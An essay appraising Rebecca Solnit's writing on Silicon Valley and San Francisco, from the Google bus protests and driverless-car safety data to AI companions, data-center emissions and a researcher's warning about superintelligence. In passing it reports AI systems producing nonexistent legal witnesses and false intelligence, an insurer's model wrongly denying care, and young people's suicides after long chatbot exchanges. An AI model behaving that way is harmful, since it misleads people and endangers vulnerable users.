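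Most of these cases came from people she knew, but outside figures support her account. Fortune's *Bus stoppage* (2013) reported that evictions were at a 12-year high and that the average rent in large apartment complexes was $3,096 a month, up nearly 12 percent in a year. Solnit put the rise in rents at 10 to 135 percent, depending on the neighborhood. The top of that range overstates the typical increase.

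People often compared the boom to the Gold Rush, and Solnit complained that they were thinking only of bearded men with pickaxes. She pointed out that an egg cost a dollar in 1849, and that about 110,000 of California's 120,000 people in 1850 were male. Hardly anyone in San Francisco had a home to cook in, so everyone ate out, as the tech workers were doing again. Shopkeepers, including Stanford, made fortunes more safely than miners. The newcomers took land from the Mexican ranchers, and the Native population fell by about four-fifths through massacre, hunger and disease. Solnit saw the same pattern in the fossil fuel boomtowns she had visited in Wyoming. Money is plentiful in a boomtown, but housing and time are scarce, and the people who arrive have little reason to care what they damage, an attitude she called "frontierism".

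The comparison works for prices but not for violence, since even a cruel eviction is much less violent than a massacre. Solnit granted that Silicon Valley's work was clean and quiet and that the industry was there to stay. She also mentioned, without drawing any conclusion from it, that downtown land became so valuable in the Gold Rush that people bought lots under the bay and filled them in. She and her critics came to argue mainly about whether the modern city should also respond to a shortage by making more room.

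The first reply came two weeks later from Vance Maverick, who had worked at Google for a couple of years and rode the bus. He agreed that evictions were bad, but asked what Solnit would change and whether she expected a few companies, with perhaps 50,000 employees in a region of seven million, to pay for everybody's public transit. The question was reasonable, and she had not answered it in her essay. Maverick suggested reducing income inequality and building denser, livelier towns all over California. Another reader, Peter Weverka, pointed out that families had been leaving the city long before Google existed, with children falling from 25 percent of the population in 1960 to 13.4 percent in 2010.

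### In the Day of the Postman

In "Google Invades," Solnit retells a friend's story about an Apple bus driver who went rogue. He dropped most of his passengers at the main campus, drove past the stop where the rest worked, and left them miles away on a street near San Jose. According to the friend, nobody on board said a word to him. Solnit joked with another friend that the passengers had probably texted headquarters for the email addresses of the people sitting next to them.

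Six months later she wrote a whole essay about this habit of mind, *Diary: In the Day of the Postman* (2013). It opens with the claim that "in or around June 1995 human character changed again". Virginia Woolf had said something similar about December 1910. (June 1995 was also the month in which City Lights published Solnit's first essay on Silicon Valley, though she does not mention it.)

Solnit argued in the London Review of Books that before the internet and the mobile phone, most people's days followed a similar pattern. The mail came once, the news came at fixed hours, and a person on the telephone was doing nothing else. People could be fully alone or fully together, but the new media kept them in between, in a steady chatter that eased loneliness "without risking real connection". She later used the term "withdrawal" for the broader retreat from streets, shops and strangers. She acknowledged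 that Facebook had helped to start the Arab Spring and that Occupy Wall Street began as a Twitter hashtag, but in both cases people still had to gather in public for anything to happen.

A reader, Hugh Cunningham, raised the historian's objection, showing that people had been saying this for at least 150 years. George Eliot mourned the death of leisure in 1859, and in 1875 W. R. Greg complained that the Victorians lived in such haste that they had "no time to reflect". Solnit might have been expected to know this, since she had written a book about how the 1870s sped up time. Cunningham's examples don't prove that nothing changed in 1995, since Greg may have been right about the railroad age and Solnit about the phone. But her direct evidence is thin. She cites a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which students who received text messages during a test scored 20 percent lower than students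 whose phones were off. This shows that interruptions harm concentration while they last, but not that people concentrate less well than they did in 1995. For that she relies on what she and her friends had noticed in themselves.

She titled the essay "We're Breaking Up" when she collected it in *The Encyclopedia of Trouble and Spaciousness*. Birkerts, who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, singled out the essay as a "chilling portrait". Solnit reissued it in her newsletter on October 9, 2026, because she had mistaken the date of a flight and had no time to write anything new. In 2013 she had mocked Google's plan for glasses that would flash messages in front of people's eyes. In her new preface to *We're Breaking Up*, Solnit (2026) wrote that the essay was "only too timely", including its criticism of what people now called "pervert glasses", meaning Meta's smart glasses.

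### The blockades

On December 9, 2013, protesters surrounded a Google bus in San Francisco and made news across the English-speaking world. Solnit reported on a second blockade, on January 21, in "Get Off the Bus", which the London Review of Books published in February 2014. About fifty people held up a Facebook bus and a Google bus on Eighth Street for half an hour while a brass band played "Sweet Dreams". One Google employee picked out a protester's sign and began dancing with it. Solnit thought this summed up the problem, because the tech workers believed they belonged to the city's counterculture and could not see why anyone resented them.

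That afternoon the city's transportation agency considered a trial program that would let the coaches use 200 public stops for $1 a stop. Solnit compared this with the $271 fine for pulling a car into a bus stop and the $2 fare for an ordinary passenger. Her comparison omits the legal limit on the fee. Streetsblog SF's *How Google Busers Can Avoid Bus Backlash* (2014) explained that $1 was the most California allowed the city to charge, and that the agency's director wished he could charge more. Critical Sustainabilities' *Google Bus* gives the trial program's fee as $3.55, which was still a small sum for Google.

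Ben Adler, of the environmental news site Grist, had already defended the buses. He called Solnit's complaint "backward and nonsensical" (quoted in KQED's *Good Read*, 2014), arguing that driving alone is more elitist than sharing a bus and far worse for the air. Solnit replied in *Resisting Monoculture*, published in the magazine Guernica in January 2014, that many riders would not make the trip without the bus. The buses made it possible to live in San Francisco and work 40 miles away. The people displaced as a result had to commute from distant suburbs without company buses.

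Both sides were using the same survey. The transportation agency had found that 49 percent of riders would drive alone if the buses stopped, which District 5 Diary (2014) took as proof that the buses kept cars off the road. Solnit emphasized the 31 percent who said they could not make the trip. Adler was right about traffic, and the buses did bring people to the city, as Solnit said. But the agency counted only about 6,500 commuters on the buses to Silicon Valley and other places outside the city, so her 31 percent comes to roughly 2,000 people in a city of more than 800,000. If all of them had left, rents would hardly have changed. HuffPost's *Target Ellis Act Evictors, Not Google Buses* noted that rents had also soared in the late 1990s, without any Google buses.

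The Buddhist Peace Fellowship's *Why Google Protesters Were Right To Disrupt Wisdom 2.0* quotes a finding by Berkeley researchers that rents within walking distance of the stops "rose up to 20 percent more rapidly" than rents farther away. But companies put stops where their employees already live, so some of that difference would exist without the buses. The blockades were far more effective at drawing attention to the evictions than stopping the buses could have been at preventing them.

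### Would more building have helped?

Adler thought that San Francisco had to "build upward". Solnit answered that it was already denser than almost any other American city, that it lacked the water, power and transit systems to support towers like Manhattan's, and that Manhattan was expensive anyway. She wrote in "Get Off the Bus" that developers were already building 48,000 homes, but that most were expensive condominiums and would arrive too late to stop the next evictions. She told Adler that good new housing for poorer families would take socialism, which she supported but said was "not on the horizon".

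Christian Nicholson, a tech worker who had moved from Paris, challenged her numbers in a letter to the *London Review of Books*. He wrote that developers were building only 4,900 of the 48,000 homes, and that the rest might have approval but most were years away. Outside a few districts, San Francisco's buildings were about three stories tall, while those in Paris were seven almost everywhere. He blamed residents who had resisted development for decades, and told Solnit that she could fight development or fight evictions but "cannot logically fight both". Gabriel Ross, a Berkeley reader who also disliked the buses, wanted more housing, including subsidized housing, and stronger protection from eviction. He thought the buses made "radical thinkers talk like reactionaries". Solnit had a letter in the same issue as Nicholson's, but she used it to complain about the magazine's cover headline.

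If Nicholson's count was right, San Francisco had not built on the scale Solnit described, so its high rents were not evidence that building fails. He made a similar point about her other example, New York, which was adding homes more slowly for its size than Houston or Atlanta. But neither point shows how far rents would fall if San Francisco did build. Nicholson relied on supply and demand for that, and he named no city where new construction had lowered rents.

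Solnit was right about timing, and Nicholson's own figures support her. If most of the homes were years away, they could not help a tenant whose landlord had just invoked the Ellis Act. Ross had the most practical answer, because a city can protect tenants from eviction while it waits for new buildings, and subsidies would make some of the new homes affordable to people priced out of the condominiums.

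San Francisco could not have solved the problem alone. Streetsblog SF's *What Drives the Google Bus* (2014) attributed the buses to zoning that kept apartments out of the suburbs around the tech campuses. Those towns accepted the offices and left other places to house the workers. Solnit had asked why people should live 40 miles from their jobs. Suburban zoning was a large part of the answer, but she directed most of her anger at the people on the bus.

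### The people on the bus

Nicholson also objected to how she wrote about tech workers. In one essay, he noted, she had compared them to insects, aliens, Prussian invaders and German tourists, and he thought readers would have been outraged if she had written about any other group that way. Solnit insisted in Guernica that she did not hate "techies". She had two computer engineers in her immediate family, and her quarrel was with a "monoculture" that was crowding out the city's other cultures. She answered the argument that landlords, not engineers, carried out the evictions by comparing the engineers to ivory collectors in China, who do not shoot the elephants themselves.

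Solnit's elephant comparison makes a serious point about responsibility, but she could have made it without the insects. A person who rents an apartment usually doesn't know how it became vacant. Her imagery barely accounts for that ignorance, or for the tech workers who agreed with her.

One of those workers, a product manager from Malaysia, wrote about meeting Solnit in an essay for The Point. She rode the bus every morning and admitted that it kept her among people like herself from the moment she left home. Solnit's writing had made her think about her own part in the city's troubles. She went to hear Solnit speak on a panel, where Solnit said that she and another panelist were "competing to see who hates Google more" and asked whether she had insulted any Google employees in the room. The product manager considered raising her hand but didn't. Afterward she found Solnit and tried to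 explain that she valued her own work, which had included self-driving cars, but did not know how to live with its effects on her neighbors. Solnit told her to keep asking questions and to "keep agitating from within".

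## From driverless cars to artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

### In the Shadow of Silicon Valley

In August 2023 cars like the ones the product manager had worked on began operating as driverless taxis in San Francisco. Solnit often rode her bicycle beside them. In "In the Shadow of Silicon Valley" (2024) she describes one that halted at a yellow light, then rolled into the intersection and stopped there when the light turned red.

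The companies call their driverless cars autonomous, a word Solnit objects to. Driving, she wrote in the London Review of Books, is "a co-operative social activity", in which people wave each other through and make eye contact before stepping off the curb. Nobody in an empty car can see a wave or hear a shout. Firefighters reported cars trying to park on their hoses, and the only way to get one to do anything was to contact the company. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had just struck. It dragged her twenty feet as it pulled over, and rescuers had to lift it off her.

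The industry says that driverless cars will eliminate human error and let disabled people travel without help. Solnit thinks it more likely that the owners want to save drivers' wages. She compares the cars to supermarket self-checkouts and the cameras that replaced toll collectors, which also save owners wages and remove small exchanges between strangers. Online shopping removed many more of these exchanges. She cites an estimate by the American Booksellers Association, itself a critic of Amazon, that the shift of spending to the company displaced 136,000 shops in 2021 alone. Neighborhood shops offer conversation as well as goods. The liquor and grocery store near her old apartment kept a ledger for elderly customers who bought on credit and paid at the end of the month.

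Solnit calls the result "the great withdrawal". People on the street look at their phones and seem to flinch when a stranger speaks to them, so she now avoids speaking to strangers herself. This shows how withdrawal can spread even to people who hate it. Her evidence for the cause is weaker. The US surgeon general listed the internet, smartphones and social media among the causes of American loneliness, but a list does not show how much each one matters, and she acknowledges that the pandemic made things worse.

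The second half of the essay is about money. "You can't really be in favour of both democracy and billionaires," she writes, because democracy depends on people taking part as equals, and a vast fortune gives its owner advantages without accountability. In 2022 San Franciscans voted to remove their district attorney, Chesa Boudin, after donors gave $7 million to the campaign against him, 80 percent of it in amounts of $50,000 or more. A group of technology investors also spent about $800 million on 50,000 acres of farmland northeast of San Francisco, where they planned to build a new city. One of them, Marc Andreessen, had joined his wife in urging the rich suburb of Atherton to drop its plans for multi-family housing, saying it would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values".

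The Atherton email is one of the best parts of the essay. Solnit's essays on the Google bus had mostly blamed the passengers, but here she criticized someone who was trying to keep apartments out of a suburb.

Her examples show that money buys influence but does not always bring victory. Voters decided the recall, and Solano County responded to furious local opposition by declaring it would not rezone the farmland. Her evidence better supports the more modest claim that billionaires get far more chances than anyone else to shape politics.

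### The dispute over safety

Avital Balwit, a reader in San Francisco, replied in April 2024 that 42,915 people had died on American roads in 2021, 13,384 of them because of drunk driving. Balwit agreed that the Cruise accident was horrible but asked why people were less appalled when human drivers did such things. She expected driverless cars to save lives, shorten commutes and free parking lots for housing.

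Balwit also wrote that driverless cars already caused far fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, but nobody could have known that in 2024. Americans drove roughly 73 million miles for each traffic death in 2021, while a comparison that Waymo's researchers published in 2024 covered only 7.1 million miles. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its cars on the road after Cruise withdrew.

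The evidence is much better now. On September 24, Waymo (2026) released new figures covering the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 82 percent fewer that caused any injury. It also reports 86 percent fewer crashes that injured cyclists, whose view of the cars Solnit had described.

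Waymo's account of its own safety needs checking. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without that adjustment, its cars still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Deaths remain hard to compare because even 271 million miles of driving would produce only about four at the national rate.

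The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. The data are older, covering 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, according to CBT News. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) puts the reduction at 35 percent in San Francisco and 76 percent in Phoenix. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain San Francisco's result. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there, but its figure covers a later period and leaves out minor collisions.

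Balwit was right about the danger, although she wrote before there was enough evidence to show it. Solnit left out the comparison with human drivers, a serious omission in an essay that describes a mangled pedestrian on its first page, though she did not claim that people drive more safely. But crash rates do not measure blocked fire engines or lost wages, and they cover Waymo's cars, not Cruise's. A city could welcome the cars for their safety record and still insist that firefighters be able to move them.

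Jan Grue, writing from Oslo in the London Review of Books that June, addressed the claim about disabled passengers by asking who would strap a passenger's wheelchair in place if the car had no driver. Grue argued that the designers had imagined a customer without disabilities, and that their purely technical solution let everyone else avoid responsibility for human vulnerability. His question supports Solnit's point that a driver does more than steer. It applies less to a blind passenger who can get in alone and may well prefer a car with no stranger in it.

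### What technology takes from us

Early in 2026 the *Guardian* published Solnit's long essay "What technology takes from us – and how to take it back". In it she extended her argument about people's withdrawal from shops and streets to include chatbots. Dense Discovery, a weekly newsletter, quoted the essay at length and described it as less about AI than about an older belief that going out into the world is a waste of time. Solnit calls this "the ideology of maximising having while minimising doing".

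She uses "doing" to mean ordinary things such as buying milk, chatting with a stranger or finding the way around a new place. A company offers to take over the task, and the customer gets the result without the trouble. But people learn to put up with difficulty and disagreement by practice, and lose the ability when they stop. Other people then seem harder to deal with, and the machine looks more attractive.

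Solnit's clearest example is AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. She objects to the qualities their promoters advertise, that they are always available and have no needs of their own. She argues that people get something out of giving, if only the sense of "being someone with something to give", and that they can't get this from a companion that needs nothing. She also sees a commercial idea behind the product, that the aim of life is to take as much as possible from others and give back as little as possible.

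This account of what a friend is for seems right, but it would take surveys rather than essays to show how many people are losing their tolerance for human company. Some users may also be choosing between a chatbot and nobody, in which case the chatbot has not replaced a friend.

Happy Dancing's *I Love Technology* (2026) shows where Solnit's contrast between having and doing is too simple. Its author, the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, was not replying to Solnit and shares much of her dislike of the industry, including its hype about AI. But Anders took up speech-to-text software because of repetitive strain injuries, and bought a robot vacuum cleaner because pushing an ordinary one hurt her back. Both let her do less, and all she lost was the pain. Solnit's examples mostly involve other people, and her argument is stronger if she limits it to such cases. She could also use Anders's complaint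 that her software sometimes produces a perfect transcript, only for an AI feature to rewrite it seconds later into something Anders did not say.

Solnit wants people to limit their use of what Silicon Valley offers and to cherish the alternatives. She also wants a language that values what cannot be counted, by which she means closer attention and better conversation rather than new words. She admits that this is harder than walking out the door. Dense Discovery described the essay as "a call to attention" more than a call to action. In 2024, however, she had blamed the emptier city partly on rents and concentrated wealth, which one person cannot change by putting down a phone.

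### The fire alarm

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the leading AI company Anthropic. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at nearly everything and could improve itself. He said the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

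Solnit (2026) wrote in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that "someone pulled the fire alarm on AI" that week. Some people thought the warning was a publicity stunt, on the theory that destructive power is exciting, which she took as a sign of how little the public trusts the industry. Her friends in the climate movement had pointed out that nobody needs to wonder whether AI might destroy the world, because the companies were already burning enormous amounts of fossil fuel to run it. She quoted a report that Amazon was backing a gas plant in Texas with 35 turbines and a capacity of 7.65 gigawatts, possibly the largest ever built in the United States.

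Solnit has no patience with people who promote AI's benefits and play down its drawbacks. When they say AI will eventually help solve climate change, she answers that the solutions already exist and people need only act on them.

She suggested that AI could add emissions on the scale of "a big new nation". Two months later, *Tech Kings vs. No Kings* (Solnit, 2026) quoted a *Guardian* report on new forecasts from the International Energy Agency. The agency expected data centers' emissions to rise 70 percent within four years and their electricity use to double by 2030, with AI causing three-quarters of the growth in electricity use. In 2025 it had estimated their emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A 70 percent rise would bring that to roughly 300 million tonnes, about what the United Kingdom emits, so her comparison holds up. That would be less than one percent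 of the world total, and some of it would come from video, banking and other services that have little to do with AI.

She also claimed in September that the uses of these systems are "for the most part questionable to disturbing". She linked to a report that Ford had rehired 350 veteran engineers after AI failed at quality control. She cited a lawyer whose brief to the New Mexico Supreme Court included witnesses who did not exist, and a CNN story about a false military intelligence report, prepared with AI, on a Chinese ship's cargo. Her other examples were a lawsuit accusing the insurer UnitedHealth of using an unreliable model to deny care to elderly patients, and young people who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots.

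These cases are serious, but they have the same weakness as the list of victories in *Hope in the Dark*. A collection of failures cannot show how often AI fails. One of the best tests of a single use is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent.

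Solnit could answer that the Swedish radiologists used a specialized program, and that nobody is building gas plants in Texas to power such programs. But general-purpose models do useful work too. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of software into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. Solnit's examples show that some employers trusted AI with work it could not do, but they do not support the phrase "for the most part".

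### Present harm or future catastrophe

Like many critics of the industry, Solnit puts present destruction before potential danger. Many people who worry about catastrophe think this is a false choice. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" (2023) that society has to deal with both, because present and future harms often have similar causes and remedies. On the left, Common Dreams' *In Praise of the Typewriter* (2026) opposed the race to superintelligence as a threat to collective well-being and urged people to choose technology that serves the public good.

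A limit on new data centers would address both the climate movement's worry and Coxon's. Running data centers entirely on solar power would address only the first, so anyone who takes Coxon's warning seriously needs more than an energy policy.

Solnit has a fair reason to be suspicious, because talk of distant danger can distract from a gas plant that needs a permit now. She also noticed that chief executives were suddenly willing to slow down and accept regulation, and that many people doubted they meant it. Coxon is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because he had just given up his job. Solnit's own work on climate also gives her a reason not to ignore forecasts. She has argued since 2003 that an uncertain future is a reason to act, and climate scientists spent decades asking people to act on a danger most could not yet see.

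### Tech kings

Solnit published *Tech Kings vs. No Kings* on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic first sold its shares to the public. She described the company's prospectus as threatening colossal disaster and promising a fantasy utopia. She wrote that AI people seemed to like the idea of a danger out of some exciting science fiction film while they dragged everyone into the familiar danger of climate change.

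Her main subject was power. She wrote that feudalism was popular in the higher ranks of Silicon Valley, using the word for the belief that a small elite should govern everyone else and answer to nobody. In 2024 she had used it for the political effect of great fortunes. She now also wrote of the "near-merger of Silicon Valley and the Trump Administration". In her view, the AI boom had propped up the stock market during Trump's second term and drawn investment away from other industries, and the companies' friendly relations with Trump had helped sustain the boom.

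There is evidence for the closeness. In her newsletter, Solnit mentioned a petition, with Elon Musk's name first, to bring back Jensen Huang, who had recently stepped down as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Four days later, Nvidia reinstated Huang and Trump claimed credit, according to NPR's "Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia" (2026).

But the two do not always want the same thing. Solnit quoted the historian Heather Cox Richardson's complaint that Chinese firms could still rent Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asian data centers because Trump had revoked the rules meant to stop them. On the day of the newsletter, a US rule took effect that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster set out its terms in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" (2026).

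Solnit also compared the tech oligarchs to absolute monarchs, a different charge from feudalism. Feudal lords held power that a king could not easily reach, while Louis XIV kept his nobles at Versailles, where he could watch them. Her example of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, is closer to Versailles than to feudalism. According to the *Guardian* report she quoted, the US government manages the terminals that Ukraine's army uses, and their access was suddenly cut back as the Trump administration pressed Ukraine to stop striking Russia's oil industry. A stronger government is the remedy if the oligarchs are beyond its reach. But if they have merged with it, strengthening it would also strengthen them, so voters would have to change the government first.

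She told readers who found the tech kings too dreary to skip to the second half, about the opposition that uses the slogan No Kings. She said she had recently wasted time arguing online with people who thought the French Revolution was entirely bad. It led to the Terror and to Napoleon, but France never went back to absolute monarchy, and the idea of the rights of man helped give rise to a movement for women's rights. She added that the French had three more revolutions in the nineteenth century.
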